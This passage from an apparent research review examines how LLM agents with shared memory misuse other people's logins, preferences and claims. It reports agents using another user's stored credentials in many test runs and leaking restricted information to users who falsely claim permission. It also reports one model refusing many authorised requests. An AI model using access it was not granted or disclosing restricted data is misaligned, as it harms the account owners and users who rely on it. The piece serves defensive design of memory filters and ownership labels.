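More information about identity didn't reliably help either. The researchers gave four models a verified list of each person's role and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts between them. Accuracy in carrying out instructions rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no clear change for the other two. In another test, the person with the highest stated authority usually had a junior job title. Three models did as well as before, but Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, so it seems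 to have relied partly on assumptions about seniority.

Models also did not reliably protect information when told who was allowed to see it. The table shows how well three models kept restricted information from unauthorised users, some of whom lied about their permissions, and how often they served authorised users. Higher is better in both columns.

| | Information protected | Authorised requests served |
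|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.3 had the best combination of the two. A single check can be misleading, since Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.6 for protection in its first response but 77.8 in its last. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 91 long conversations among several people, also concludes that current memory agents are far from reliable at being useful, respecting access rules and forgetting on request.

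### Why did a name work for logins but not for claims?

The results seem to conflict. A name beside a login changed what agents did, but Kwon found that agents followed confident wording whether or not a claim had a source. The percentages aren't comparable, since So and colleagues built a situation that makes misuse likely, while Hu and colleagues counted confirmed cases among failures. The follow-up tests within each study are more useful for explaining why the results differ.

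Part of the explanation is that the names in these labels give different kinds of information. From "Norman's Gmail login", an agent working for Denise can tell that the login is the wrong one for her task. "A user states that Alice is an admin" gives the origin of the claim, but the claim is still about Alice and may still be true. An agent that reads the label correctly therefore has a clear reason to reject the login but only a vague reason to doubt the claim. A label for a claim may work better if it states what the source is entitled to decide. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests labels that record this authority. They made agents considerably more selective about which claims they acted on. In one complete system, labels assigned automatically by a program eliminated unauthorised actions without reducing success on authorised tasks, though they couldn't restore anything that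 consolidation had already deleted.

The position of the name probably matters too. With the list format, moving the owner from the end of the line to the front cut misuse from 23 runs to 4 for DeepSeek and from 28 to 3 for Sonnet. When "Norman's" was written before the login, misuse occurred in 8 runs for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet. These versions also differ in grammar, so position may not be the only cause. Format had only a small effect in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, which is consistent with this because all three formats put the name before the message.

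Seeing that a login doesn't match the requester helps some agents avoid using it. AppWorld tasks begin with the user's name, email address and phone number. Agents used a login labelled with someone else's name in 1 of 390 runs with this introduction and 9 of 95 without it. GPT-5.4 relied more on the introduction when the name on the login was in a tag at the end. It used the wrong login in 15 of 35 runs with the full introduction and 25 without it. Restoring only the user's name made no difference, but restoring the email address and phone number reduced this to 20, so GPT-5.4 may have been comparing the contact details with the username.

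But matching a name to a username can't be the whole explanation, because when the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each used the unnamed login in 17 of 35 runs and never used the named one.

Giving the agent an alternative reduced misuse the most. When the list included the user's own login as well as the other person's, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet, even without names. Listing three wrong logins instead of one also reduced misuse, to 10 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet, perhaps because the agent could see that they couldn't all be right. Even in the stress test, an agent that rejected the wrong login could look up the right password. Someone else's preference is more tempting when the user has expressed none, because an agent that rejects it has nothing to use instead. But the lack of an alternative doesn't explain every misuse,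 since in the milk tea case the user's own memory contained the answer.

In the best-supported account, a label works well when it names the person the item belongs to, the name comes early, the agent knows whom it is serving, and the agent has something else to use. No experiment here tests that combination on different kinds of content. A direct test would give the same agents a login, a preference and a claim, each labeled with the same name in the same place, and vary whether the user's own information was available.

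### What to filter and what to label

Even the best result for labels, zero errors in 35 runs, is compatible with a true error rate of up to 10%. In 720 follow-up runs that named the other person in the sentence, So and colleagues found no misuse, which lowers the limit to about 0.5% if the runs are treated as independent. That may be acceptable for a naming convention, but an agent that handles thousands of logins needs something stricter.

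A retrieval filter should therefore remove items that would be wrong to use for Bob however the model interprets them, including other people's passwords, permissions and private preferences. Excluding Alice's preferences reduces accuracy only slightly, because their ideal weight is close to zero once Bob has expressed his own. Labels are better for items that Bob can use but should interpret in light of where they came from.

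| Item | Treatment in Bob's session | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's database password | Filter | Bob's task should use his own |
| "OK to push straight to the main branch" | Filter | Alice's permission doesn't cover Bob's agent |
| "Prefers helper functions without type annotations" | Filter | It could fill a gap that Bob should fill |
| "Bob wants a docstring on every public function" | Label with Bob as subject and Alice as source | It concerns Bob, but it is hearsay |
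| "Export tests fail unless the local database is running" | Label with source and date | It is useful to everyone but may be out of date |
| The module's helpers have no annotations | Label as a description of the module | Bob may want new code to match |
| Export code that the agent wrote for Alice | Label with her original request | The code may contain choices she made for one task |

Filters can fail too. According to *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), a memory system called AgentMemory failed tests of separation between users and between scopes, and a later bug report found that one of its search functions didn't filter by agent. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), semantic search returned entries that it should have withheld in 43.9% of 164 attempts, and fetching by ID returned them in all 164.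 All 80 attempts to reach the memory of a separate group of agents failed, so that system enforced the separation between groups but not the access limits within them.

A second check can catch some of these errors. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment, MemLeak, in which any one of three measures stopped pooled retrieval from returning another user's entries: separate stores, an ownership filter, or an ownership check on the retrieved notes. An application can filter by owner, then check ownership again just before it builds the prompt. Low error rates in a test aren't a reason to skip these steps. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns that its own low leakage figures don't justify shared memory without access control.

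Using filters and labels together should make errors much rarer, because agents would see fewer wrong logins and be less likely to use the ones they saw. If a filter missed one wrong login in 100 and agents used one in 300 of those that got through, the combined rate would be one in 30,000. This assumes that the two fail independently, but one wrong record can make both fail. If the application records Bob as the owner of Alice's password, the filter will let it through and the label will mark it as the right one to use.

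A note's owner must therefore come from the login at the time of writing. When So and colleagues tried to reconstruct the owner later with a language model, it identified the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, but of none whose usernames were phone numbers. A filter based on these guesses stopped the misuse but left the memory empty for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks, mostly because the retrieved notes belonged to other people. An empty memory did little harm in these tasks because the agent could look up the right password. If the agent needs a preference instead, it can ask Bob.

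For the remaining items, the application can name the subject first and identify the source separately. "Bob's preference, reported by Alice in April: docstrings on every public function" is clearer than the original note with "[Alice]" at the end. The prompt should also name the current user so that the agent can compare that name with the label.

A team can check whether its agent uses these labels by running a task several times with a note labeled "Alice's preference" and several more times with the same note labeled "Bob's preference". The filter has to be off, and the code should give no other hint about style. If Bob's new functions have the same style under both labels, the agent is probably ignoring the name.
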